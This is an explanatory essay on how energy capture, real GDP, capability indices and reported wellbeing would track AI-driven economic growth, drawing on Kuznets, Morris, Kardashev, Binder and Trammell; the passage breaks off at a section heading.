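# What to Measure When AI Drives Growth: Energy, GDP, Capability and Wellbeing

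## What an aggregate measure does, and the four kinds compared here

An aggregate measure is one number that summarises the state of a whole society or economy. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Other measures add up the energy a society uses, score what its people or machines can do, or average people's ratings of their own lives. Rich countries tend to do well on most of these measures, so the choice among them matters little for everyday purposes, but artificial intelligence (AI) may change that. If machines take over much of human work, one measure could rise steeply while another barely moves, and governments would then have to decide which to count as progress.

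### Four uses of one number

Governments and researchers use these numbers in four ways. They use them to describe the present, as when a statistical office reports that output fell last quarter, and to forecast. They also use them to trigger policies. For example, European Union rules allow a disciplinary procedure against a member state once its budget deficit passes 3 percent of GDP. Finally, they use them to set goals, as China's government does with its annual growth target.

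A measure has to meet different requirements depending on its use. A measure used for description should be accurate, but it can arrive late. One used for forecasting can be crude if it moves before the outcome being forecast. One used to trigger policy needs fast data and small revisions, because a government cannot easily undo a policy it adopted on a wrong first estimate. One used as a goal has to keep tracking what it is meant to improve, even in new circumstances and while people are trying to raise it.

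So a measure that suits one use may not suit another. The economist Philip Trammell (2026) gives a stylised example in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, using real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for price changes. In his example, the supply of food grows 5 percent a year. Inventors may later add string quartets, whose supply grows 2.5 percent a year, and then haircuts, at about 1.7 percent. As food becomes plentiful, people spend more of their money on whatever is still scarce, so long-run growth in real GDP falls towards the rate of the slowest-growing good. Real GDP grows at 5 percent for ever in a world with only food, but its growth ends up near 1.7 percent in a world with all three goods, even though people there have just as much food, as well as music and haircuts.

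Within either world, GDP works well as a description, since the country with the higher figure can afford more and later decades are better than earlier ones. But a planner who chose between the worlds by their growth rates would pick the poorer one. Trammell believes that the link between growth and prosperity across possible futures is weak in reality too. He argues from illustrations and doesn't estimate how likely each future is, so he shows that the problem can arise but not how large it is.

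A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something that matters but is hard to measure. Every number discussed here is a proxy. A proxy becomes a target when somebody ties rewards, budgets or careers to it. People then have a reason to move the number itself, and it tends to stop tracking what it stood for (Goodhart's law).

### What each kind counts

Energy capture is all the energy a society takes from its surroundings in food, fuel and materials. It is usually expressed in kilocalories per person per day, but watts also work. A human body uses roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day, or about 100 watts, and the rest of the energy captured goes into heating, transport, animals and machines. Because the measure doesn't need prices, historians can apply it to both foragers and factory towns. It doesn't measure how much people benefit from the energy.

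Real GDP is measured in money, such as dollars or euros, at constant prices. Hulten and Nakamura (2022), in *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?*, caution against treating it as a single uniform product sold in a store. Statisticians build it from many tables. Before adjusting for price changes, they can in principle reach the same total from what buyers spend, what sellers receive, what production costs, or what workers and owners earn. To calculate real growth, they average the growth of all goods, weighted by what people spend on each.

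"Capability index" can mean two different things. An index of human capability is a composite score of what people can do and be. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head on a scale from 0 to 1. An index of AI capability combines the results of AI systems on many tests. Neither kind has a natural unit, so the points on its scale depend on which components its makers chose and how they weighted them.

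Reported wellbeing is what people say about their own lives. Survey respondents usually rate their life as a whole from 0 to 10, and the national figure is the average rating. Unlike GDP, this figure has an upper limit. Hulten and Nakamura would keep GDP as the headline measure and report an index of this kind beside the money figures, in accounts attached to GDP, because they see the size of the economy and the extent of economic progress as different questions.

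### Kuznets and the origin of GDP

Simon Kuznets, the economist who built the first official American estimates of national income, drew much the same distinction. The United States entered the Great Depression with no government figure for the size of its economy. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette secured a resolution in 1932 ordering an estimate of national income, because he thought federal spending could end the slump and wanted data to direct it. The Department of Commerce borrowed Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute, to run the work.

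His report, the Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), reached the Senate in January 1934. It added up all commodities and personal services at their market value and subtracted the materials and equipment used up in making them. In June, Kuznets (1934) published revised figures in a bulletin, *National Income, 1929-1932*. He estimated that income produced fell by 53 percent between 1929 and 1932, from $83.0 billion to $39.4 billion. Income paid out to individuals fell by less, 40 percent, because businesses had run up large losses. Part of the fall in income produced was due to lower prices. At constant prices, he estimated that it fell by roughly 30 to 40 percent.

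These results depended on what he left out. He omitted housework, which he thought enormous, because nobody could value it reliably. He omitted most earnings from odd jobs for lack of data, and earnings from crime because the law was the only available guide to what society regarded as a service. During the slump, families did more for themselves and more people seem to have lived on odd jobs. The Department of Commerce report states that leaving out odd jobs exaggerates the decline, and that leaving out housework makes the total a poorer guide to the nation's productivity in those years.

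A section on "uses and abuses" then warns against inferring welfare from total income. Welfare depends on how income is distributed among people, which a total does not show. Market prices also depend on that distribution, since the same personal service sells for more where there is a rich upper class. And no income figure accounts for how hard or unpleasant the work was. The report concludes that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". Later critics of GDP often repeat this line, but the same section also grants that income per head, corrected for prices, gives some indication of movements in economic welfare. Kuznets objected to inferring a 30 percent fall in welfare from a 30 percent fall in income, though he did not think income figures useless for judging welfare.

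In 1937 Kuznets wrote that it would be valuable to have estimates of national income that subtracted "dis-service", including all spending on armaments. The economist Diane Coyle, in a passage reprinted in Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, writes that this view lost because the president would soon want a measure of total productive capacity that did not show arms purchases as a loss of output. The Department of Commerce had published national income regularly since 1935, and in 1942 it moved to gross national product, GDP's close forerunner, according to a history from the College of Coastal Georgia. The new measure suited wartime planners, who needed to know how much the country could produce.

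### What "AI-driven growth" covers

The phrase can mean anything from slightly faster office work to an economy that hardly needs workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, describes much of this range for the United States up to 2030. Its model treats the economy as many separate tasks. AI takes over some, speeds up others and does not affect the rest, while displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere.

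In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, an effect on the scale of the internet's. In the substantial scenario, it is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32 percent higher and growing 15 percent a year, workers receive 45 percent of all income, down from 60 percent today, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers are out of a job. The economists attach no probabilities to these scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

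The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so it does not cover the far end of the range. In an ordinary economy, each machine added to a fixed number of workers raises output by less than the one before. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, that limit disappears and output grows in proportion to the stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek review the theory in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* and find that full automation of production would by itself raise growth dramatically and shrink labour's share of income, though wages could rise or fall. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

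Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and others in the industry have suggested much higher rates. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. For AI capabilities to raise GDP that fast, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and consumers would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, when they may prefer to spend on what remains scarce. They also suggest considering how large the economy would become at a given growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year, which would already be extraordinary for a rich country. Growing tenfold in the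 same period would require 16.6 percent a year.

The more modest forecasts also differ widely. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 studies, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that used the same formula but reached very different answers because their assumptions differed.

### Where things stand in 2026

*Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, presents the most systematic attempt to see whether a transformation has begun, the Takeoff Tracker, now called the Transformation Tracker. It follows twelve U.S. data series that would be expected to rise if AI were driving explosive growth. The lab's reading of July 1, 2026 was as follows.

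| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity (output not explained by labour or capital) | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Real interest rates | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest of any sector | Neutral |
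| Computing and related equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the count is now six neutral, four mild and two strong, compared with seven, three and two in May. The lab sees "no decisive evidence".

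For each series, the lab fits a trend to the data up to 2019, then simulates the values that would have been likely if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A recent value at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild. The lab chose this baseline deliberately, so that a persistent rise would count as evidence. A series can therefore be rated "strong" just by continuing to rise as it did before ChatGPT was released, and the lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing a long upward trend. A break in output or productivity would be much harder to explain without AI, but the readings for those are neutral.

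Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, has been more optimistic. In February he estimated that American productivity had risen about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and argued that the economy was moving into a "harvest phase" after years of investment (Fortune, 2026). Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity small so far and attribute the pickup to causes that predate generative AI. One good year is weak evidence for a new phase, particularly when the estimate depends on job figures that had just undergone a large revision.

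Totals can also hide differences between groups. In the payroll records that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks, employment has grown 1.1 percent a year since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. The gap is much wider among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment has fallen 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed.

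A calm reading today is also weak evidence about 2030. Korinek and colleagues point out that the muted data fit both a modest future and the very beginning of an extreme one, since their scenarios hardly differ before 2028. Three of the six neutral indicators also depend on real GDP, so they could stay flat through a transformation if AI's benefits came mainly as free or entirely new goods. The lab wanted an indicator of productivity growth that the official accounts miss, but found no regular estimates to use.

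### Three tests

Anyone choosing among energy capture, GDP, capability indices and reported wellbeing needs to know three things about each. The first is what it tracks, including which goods, people and activities it counts and how closely it follows the thing people care about. The second is when it diverges from the other measures. For example, a family that stops eating out and cooks at home lowers GDP, but uses about as much energy as before and may be just as satisfied with life. The third is what happens when somebody tries to maximise it, which good past correlations do not settle. A government could raise energy capture simply by wasting energy, for example by heating buildings with the windows open.

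## Energy capture: how it is measured and what it tracks

The most detailed long-run series of energy capture comes from the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris, who wanted to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world. Some scholars believed the West had been ahead for thousands of years, others that it pulled ahead only with the industrial revolution. Morris thought they kept disagreeing because they were measuring different things. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) therefore built a numerical index of what he calls social development, roughly a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done. He scored East and West on this index from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE, with energy capture as its foundation.

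### What counts as captured energy

Morris defines food, fuel and materials broadly. Food includes the feed of animals that people eat or put to work. Fuel includes everything from firewood and coal to wind, water and nuclear power, and raw materials include whatever people build with, wear or make into tools. The amount people eat cannot change much, because people who eat far less than 2,000 kilocalories a day weaken and die, and those who eat well over 3,000 become obese. But a richer diet takes more energy to produce. Farmers need about ten calories of feed for each calorie of meat, so a modern meat-heavy diet represents some 10,000 kilocalories a day. Most of the growth in energy capture since the Ice Age has been in fuel and materials.

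The figures are for the most developed part of the West at each date, which Morris calls its core. The core's location changes over time, so they do not follow any one country. The last column converts his figures to watts, with one watt equal to about 20.6 kilocalories a day.

| Date | Western core | Kilocalories per person per day | Watts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | South-west Asia | 4,000 | 190 |
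| 5000 BCE | South-west Asia | 8,000 | 390 |
| 1000 BCE | Egypt | 20,000 | 970 |
| 100 CE | Central Mediterranean | 31,000 | 1,500 |
| 700 CE | Egypt, Syria and Iraq | 25,000 | 1,200 |
| 1400 CE | Mediterranean basin | 26,000 | 1,300 |
| 1700 CE | France, Britain, Netherlands | 32,000 | 1,500 |
| 1800 CE | France, Britain | 38,000 | 1,800 |
| 1900 CE | Germany, France, Britain, United States | 92,000 | 4,500 |
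| 2000 CE | United States | 230,000 | 11,000 |

In the East, Morris puts the Yangzi delta at 36,000 kilocalories in 1800, almost level with Britain, and Japan at 104,000 in 2000.

### From statistics to guesses

Morris started with the year he knew best, 2000, for which he had official statistics, and worked backwards. For 1900 and 1800, he combined records of fossil fuels with estimates of wood and other plant matter, which households gathered without keeping records. He estimated that fuel and materials from plants still supplied 43,000 of the 92,000 kilocalories in 1900, slightly more than fossil fuels did. He next estimated figures for Greece and Rome, then for Ice Age foragers, and finally filled in the periods between. He used a diagram that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971 as a first guide to each kind of society, though it had only six data points and cited no sources.

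Where he lacks statistics, he often reasons by elimination. His figure of 32,000 for 1700 is a guess. If the true figure had been above 35,000, a rise to only 38,000 by 1800 would leave too little extra energy for the new industries and transport. If it had been below 30,000, it would be hard to explain how trade, farming and industry grew so vigorously after 1400. He thinks the guess is probably within 10 percent of the truth.

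The Roman figure is much less certain. Economic historians estimate the empire's GDP by starting with the food people needed and adding at most 75 percent for everything else. The highest of these estimates, converted into energy, is about 12,700 kilocalories a day for Italy. Morris adds about 400 percent and gets 31,000. He argues that the GDP estimates miss most of the firewood and building materials, and that archaeologists keep finding signs of high consumption, including large houses with good plumbing and a rubbish mound in Rome with the remains of 25 million oil jars. But nobody can convert these finds into kilocalories precisely, and Morris only suspects that 400 percent is right.

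Other scholars question more than Morris's estimates for Rome. Malanima (2013), in *Energy Consumption in the Roman World*, argues that all agrarian societies from the fifth millennium BCE to the nineteenth century lived on food, firewood and fodder, and used the same amount of energy per head. In Morris's series, energy use per head nearly quadruples between 5000 BCE and 100 CE. Jones (2013), in a review of Morris's later book *The Measure of Civilization*, finds guesses throughout the scores and warns that errors may multiply when a scholar fits weak evidence into uncertain categories.

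Morris checks his index by raising and lowering the scores by 10 and 20 percent, and the broad pattern holds. In another review, *Developing Scales of Development*, Currie (2014) finds it hard to tell whether those margins are wide enough. For Rome they are too narrow, since the rival estimates differ by a factor of more than two. The evidence for the jump after 1800 is much stronger. Malanima also finds that world energy use per head at least doubled between 1820 and 1913. Energy capture therefore reliably separates industrial societies from agrarian ones, but it is a poor way to rank agrarian societies.

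### One trait among four

Morris's other three traits are organisation (which he measures by the size of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. On each trait, the leading society in 2000 gets 250 points, and every other society scores in proportion. The United States gets 250 for energy, and Japan gets 113 because it captures less than half as much energy per person.

Because cities, armies and computers all run on energy, Morris tried measuring energy capture alone and got nearly the same history. The West still leads for about 90 percent of the period, the East still leads from roughly 550 to 1750 CE, and both still reach a limit at a little over 30,000 kilocalories that only fossil fuels allowed them to pass. He keeps the other traits because they grew faster than energy capture in the twentieth century. Energy capture per person rose two and a half times in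 the Western core, while the largest city quadrupled in size, war-making capacity rose fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold.

The close match between the two indices is weaker evidence than it seems. Currie points out that energy generally supplies 75 percent or more of the total score, so the full index could hardly differ much from energy alone. The scaling explains much of this. If war-making rose fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold between 1900 and 2000, each reaching 250 points, they were worth only about 5 and 3 points in 1900, when energy was already worth 100. City sizes are a better check. Currie considers them the most objective of Morris's data, and on their own they show much the same rises and falls.

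Morris does not claim that a higher score means a better society, and he warns against using his index to rank communities by their morals. Modern Japan scores far above medieval Japan, but he does not think this shows whether its people are happier. The scores also leave out the environmental damage caused by development.

### The Kardashev scale

Adding up energy use over a whole civilisation, rather than per person, gives the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964, when he was considering what signals alien civilisations might be able to send. He sorted them into three types, by whether they commanded power on the scale of a planet, a star or a galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

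K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

P is the civilisation's power use in watts. Type I is 10^16 watts, Type II is 10^26 and Type III is 10^36. Each increase of 0.1 on the scale means ten times as much power.

Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. Malanima's world average for 2016, 57,000 kilocalories per person per day or about 2,800 watts, gives the same total when multiplied by a population of about 7.5 billion. The logarithm of 2 × 10^13 is 13.3, so K = (13.3 − 6) / 10 = 0.73. Type I would require 500 times as much power. If energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, humanity would reach Type I in about 270 years (ln 500 / ln 1.023). If it doubled every year, that would take about nine years, since a 500-fold increase is almost exactly nine doublings.

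Fuels and reactors on Earth could not safely supply all of that energy. Releasing 10^16 watts would add about 20 watts of heat to each square metre of the planet's surface, roughly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

Collecting sunlight in space avoids this problem, and Elon Musk's company SpaceX aims to do it. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as solar-powered data centres, which it described as a first step towards a Kardashev Type II civilisation. Musk repeated the phrase in February, when SpaceX bought his AI company xAI. He estimated that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing annually. That is 10^11 watts, about half a percent of what humanity uses now, and at that steady pace even Type I would be 100,000 years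 away. The goal only makes sense if the launch rate keeps growing enormously. Using energy capture as a target also ignores efficiency, because a chip that did the same work on half the power would lower K. The physical output targets of Soviet and Chinese planners had the same weakness.

### Why forecasters of automated industry count physical output

Some forecasters think energy use and physical production could double every year, far faster than they grow today, once production needs no human workers. They measure this growth in machines, materials and electricity because they doubt that prices would mean much in such an economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that when machines make everything, including more machines, goods become so cheap that converting them into GDP tells you little. He adds that military power and material abundance depend on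 how much gets built, whatever its price.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. He starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, might show how much electricity, ore and machining goes into the metal. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy must also produce, and uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole economy can grow.

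Suppose, for example, that an economy has a single industry, in which $100 of machinery produces another $100 of machinery in a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If the owners reinvest all of the new machinery, the stock doubles every year. If they reinvest half, it grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in about 20 months.

Binder's results for the full tables are close to this. His automated economy doubles roughly every year if it reinvests everything, and every 20 months if it reinvests half. Construction delays lengthen the one-year doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring it closer to two. Today's economy can't grow this fast because extra factories would have no one to staff them. People also consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

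These speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, from Binder's longer series, starts from the present American economy, which makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal to grow that fast immediately. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. If all energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, the nine doublings to Type I would take 13 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* considers how much faster growth could be if producers redesigned their methods around nearly free labour, using only techniques that exist or once existed.

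In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar count robots and other machines that do physical work, and reach a similar answer by a rougher method. American manufacturers in 2022 produced value worth about half of their physical capital, which suggests that the capital could copy itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, largely because AI could manage factories better. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They think AI could raise physical output about tenfold even before robots take over the work, by directing human workers and bringing more people into manual jobs. Later, the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. They base their suggested upper limit, a doubling in days or weeks, on how fast fruit flies and rats can breed. They call their work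 a rough research note, and the biological comparison is its weakest part.

Neither calculation estimates how likely any of this is. One commentator, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder says that current systems are not close to AGI, and he expects regulation to slow deployment. He is less worried that a few tasks machines can't do would limit growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, he reasons, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

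Even if he is right about the speed, the fastest-growing economy in his model mostly makes machinery, materials, energy and factories. Someone who measured only its power consumption would see spectacular progress, even though its people might not yet have any more to eat, wear or enjoy.

### Whether more energy makes people better off

*Human well-being and per capita energy use* (Jackson et al., 2022) compared energy use with nine outcomes in 140 countries between 1971 and 2018. The outcomes included life expectancy, infant mortality, food supply, sanitation, access to electricity and reported happiness. Most improved steeply as energy use rose from very low levels, then flattened somewhere between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person a year.

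In Morris's units, 75 gigajoules a year is about 49,000 kilocalories a day. This is between his figures for the Western core in 1800 and 1900, and about a fifth of the American level in 2000. The world average in 2018 was 79 gigajoules, so an equal share would in principle have been enough for everyone to reach the flat part of the curve.

Some of the flattening occurs because the outcomes have upper limits. No country can connect more than 100 percent of its homes to electricity, and happiness scores stop at 10. The comparison also doesn't show that energy caused the improvements, since countries that use more energy tend to be richer and better governed. And energy use is understated for a country that imports its steel and cement, because the energy used to make them counts towards the exporter's total. Still, the United States uses several times as much energy per person as the threshold,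 and the benefit is hard to find in these outcomes.

A different approach is to list what people need and add up the energy required to provide it. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues did this in *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020) for a list that included housing, heating and cooling, clean water, health care, schooling, transport and phones. They concluded that about 15 gigajoules per person a year could be enough in 2050. This is final energy, the energy that reaches users after losses in power stations, so it can't be compared directly with the 75 gigajoules. The estimate also assumes the best available technology everywhere and very little inequality, which makes it a floor that no country is likely to reach soon.

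### Efficiency and waste

Fifteen gigajoules a year is about 10,000 kilocalories a day, a third of what Morris estimates for Roman Italy, though his figure also includes food and raw materials. No Roman had a refrigerator or a hospital with electric light. A modern household could have both on so little energy mainly because it gets far more out of each unit. An open fire sends much of its heat up the chimney, while a heat pump can deliver about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. An LED lamp gives the same light as a filament bulb with about a sixth of the power.

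Energy intensity, the energy a country uses per unit of real GDP, has been falling for decades in most rich countries. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the United States used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, although its real GDP grew by about 60 percent. Judged by energy capture alone, the country made no progress in those 23 years. Better technology explains some of the difference, but some comes from the shift towards services and imported goods, so a fall in energy intensity can overstate the gain in efficiency.

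Much of the energy a society captures is lost as waste heat. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimates that power stations, engines and other equipment lose roughly two-thirds of the energy used in the United States this way. Cutting this waste can look like a decline in energy capture. For example, a coal plant burns about three units of fuel for every unit of electricity it sells. If solar panels replace the plant and statisticians count only the electricity, recorded energy use falls by two-thirds, although customers receive the same amount of power. The Energy Information Administration adopted this way of counting in 2023, while some other statistics still count solar power as the amount of fuel it displaces.

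AI is likely to make power use an even worse measure of useful work. Binder observes that the cost of a fixed level of AI capability falls rapidly each year. Part of the drop comes from needing less computation, so a data centre can do much more intellectual work next year with the same power.

### Energy as a source of options

Defenders of energy capture can reply that energy matters for what people could do with it, including things nobody does yet. Morris, in *Prosperity in the very long run*, argues that once people have the 2,000 or so kilocalories a day that keep them alive, they can turn the surplus into whatever makes them feel prosperous, such as stocks and bonds, churches or hospitals. On this view, the flattening near 75 gigajoules shows only the limits of today's uses. Removing carbon dioxide from the air, for example, is a use that barely exists so far. Present methods need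 about 7 gigajoules a tonne, so removing the roughly 14 tonnes that an average American emits in a year would take about 100 gigajoules, more than the supposed saturation level.

This is a good argument for cheap energy, but energy capture measures how much energy people use, not how cheap it is. When the price of electricity falls, a town can afford to do more, even if it keeps using the same amount. Energy capture rises only when people use more, whether or not the extra use does them any good. For those who worry about running down the universe's finite resources, high use is also partly a drawback. A measure of what a society could do would have to include the price of energy, or how much energy the society could supply on demand.

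## Real GDP: how it is calculated and when it parts from prosperity

Energy capture counts a kilocalorie the same whether it heats a hospital or an empty warehouse. Real GDP weights each good by what people spend on it, which is how statisticians can combine steel and haircuts in one figure. Over a short period, its growth rate is

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

where each g on the right is the growth in one good's quantity, and each s is that good's share of total spending. If a good takes 20 percent of spending and its quantity grows 1 percent, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. In an economy that saves nothing, these are the goods that people consume. Actual GDP also counts new machines, buildings and government services.

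### Chain-weighting

Spending shares change over time, so statisticians must choose which year's shares to use. Using a single base year gives absurd results when a price collapses. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At the old prices, the juice would be worth more than everything else people produce, and GDP would rise enormously, though people would have gained only free juice. Up-to-date weights would reflect the fall in the juice's price to almost nothing and the fall in its share of spending.

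Most developed countries therefore revise the weights every year, as Fridson notes in *GDP*, a review of Diane Coyle's history of the measure. Suppose an economy makes only apples and oranges. In the first year it produces 100 apples at $1 each and 50 oranges at $2 each. In the second year it produces 100 of each, all at $1. At first-year prices, output rises from $200 to $300, or 50 percent. At second-year prices, it rises from $150 to $200, or 33 percent. A common method multiplies 1.5 by 1.33 and takes the square root, which gives growth of 41 percent.

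Statisticians then link these yearly results into a chain. The textbook *Essentials of Economics in Context* (2024) describes how they set a reference year to 100 and raise it by each year's growth rate in turn, so the second year of the apples-and-oranges economy would be 141. Countries differ in how they average the two sets of prices, but with chain-weighting a good always counts for more in the years when people spend more on it.

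### Tastes that make the formula work

This average measures welfare well if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that if prices stay the same, people spend the same share of their budget on each good however rich they become. A family that spends 30 percent of a small income on food would still spend 30 percent on food after winning the lottery. Economists can then describe everyone's tastes with a function U that doubles whenever all quantities double. People prefer a basket of goods with a higher U, but doubling U doesn't mean they are twice as happy.

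Under these conditions, real GDP grows at the same rate as U. Write x for a good's quantity, p for its price, and Uᵢ for the extra U from one more unit of good i. Then

g = Σ pᵢxᵢgᵢ / Σ pᵢxᵢ = Σ Uᵢxᵢgᵢ / Σ Uᵢxᵢ = growth rate of U

The first fraction writes out the spending shares. The second follows because shoppers adjust what they buy until prices are proportional to the extra U that each good brings. The numerator of the second fraction is then the total rise in U, and its denominator is U itself, by Euler's theorem for functions that double when all their inputs double.

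Because U depends only on what people have now, it doesn't matter how they got there. If people always spend half their money on food and half on clothes, each good's growth always has a weight of one half, so total growth is the same whether food doubles before clothes or after.

Trammell distinguishes this problem from the familiar complaints that GDP leaves out housework, free software and good weather. Statisticians could in principle fill those gaps by finding out what people would pay for each. But better data cannot help when tastes differ or are not homothetic, because there is then no single U for real GDP to measure.

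Real GDP can diverge from prosperity partly because tastes are not homothetic, meaning that as people get richer, they change the share of income they spend on different goods even if relative prices stay the same. The statistician Ernst Engel reported in 1857 that poorer families spend a larger share of their income on food, and later studies have found the same in many countries. Productivity figures have the same weakness because economists calculate them from real GDP.

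### Food and string quartets

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) work through a version of the example with two goods, food and string quartets. At first the economy produces only food, and its output grows 5 percent a year. Quartets arrive later, and once they are established, their number grows 1 percent a year.

People can get only so much satisfaction from either good. If c is the amount consumed, satisfaction from one good is

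u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ) / (1−θ), with θ greater than 1

The last term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows, so satisfaction approaches a ceiling, ū. The constant c̄ ensures that consuming nothing gives no satisfaction. These tastes are not homothetic, which means that scaling two offers up equally can change which one a person prefers. Someone choosing between a loaf of bread and a crumb with a few seconds of music would take the loaf. If both offers were a million times larger, they would choose the other one, because a million loaves give little more satisfaction than a few, while the other offer now includes plenty of both food and music.

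As food becomes abundant, an extra meal becomes worth less relative to an extra concert. The relative price of concerts rises, and so does their share of spending. Measured growth falls as follows.

| Quartets' share of spending | Contribution of food (points) | Contribution of quartets (points) | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4% |
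| Approaching 100% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0% |

Real GDP would have kept doubling every 14 years without quartets, but with them it eventually doubles only every 70 years, so the gap in real GDP between the two worlds grows without limit. Yet people are better off with quartets, since they have given up no food to get them.

Economists call this slowdown Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that playing a quartet takes as many musicians today as it did in Mozart's time. As an economy gets much better at making other things, it spends more and more on what it can't speed up. Trammell and Jones show that growth can slow in this way because people have gained something.

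Trammell and Jones argue that it doesn't help to defend GDP as a measure of production that was never supposed to measure welfare. The world without quartets ends up with far more GDP but is still not the better one. It doesn't produce more of anything, and its physical output differs only in lacking quartets.

### Same start, same finish, different growth

Suppose people enjoy quartets for a few decades and then lose them. They end up with only food, and the same amount of it as if nobody had ever invented quartets, yet their real GDP is lower. Growth slowed while quartets took up much of their spending, and GDP fell when the quartets disappeared. Economists call this path dependence, because real GDP depends on how consumption changed along the way as well as on where it ended up.

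Real GDP growth can depend on the order of events even when nothing disappears. Imagine that people spend 80 percent of their money on food and 20 percent on music, and that the quantity of each then doubles. When food doubles, people have nearly enough of it, and music's share of spending rises to a third. When music doubles, the shares don't change. (Satisfaction equal to ln(music) − 4/food would produce this behaviour, with both quantities starting at 1.) If food doubles first, real GDP rises 67 percent, the doubling of music adds 26 percent, and total growth is 110 percent. If music doubles first, while its share is still a fifth, it adds 15 percent, food adds its 67 percent, and total growth is 91 percent, although people end up with the same quantities of both.

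Differences between people can have the same effect. If two groups prefer different goods and take turns being rich, real GDP grows more when the output of each group's preferred goods rises while that group is rich.

In an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell concluded from this that "real GDP is not a quantity". He imagined a second United States, identical to the real one in 1950 and in 2025, but where the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Unless everyone has the same fixed, homothetic tastes, he said, some reordering of those 75 years would produce any given growth figure, even with perfect measurement. His interviewer, Anson Ho, preferred to call real GDP a quantity that depends on history, like work in physics. The work done to bring a gas to its present state depends on the route taken, whereas the energy stored in it depends only on that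 state.

These cases are extreme and don't show how much path dependence distorts the growth figures of actual countries. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) describes a less contrived case, in which three model countries start and finish in the same condition, yet standard methods put their annual growth anywhere from 2 to 3.5 percent. The paper credits the economist Alexander Konüs with defining a measure that does not depend on the path, but he had to assume that everyone's tastes keep the same form in all times and places. Statisticians would also need to know those tastes, which they cannot read directly from prices.

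### Across countries and across possible futures

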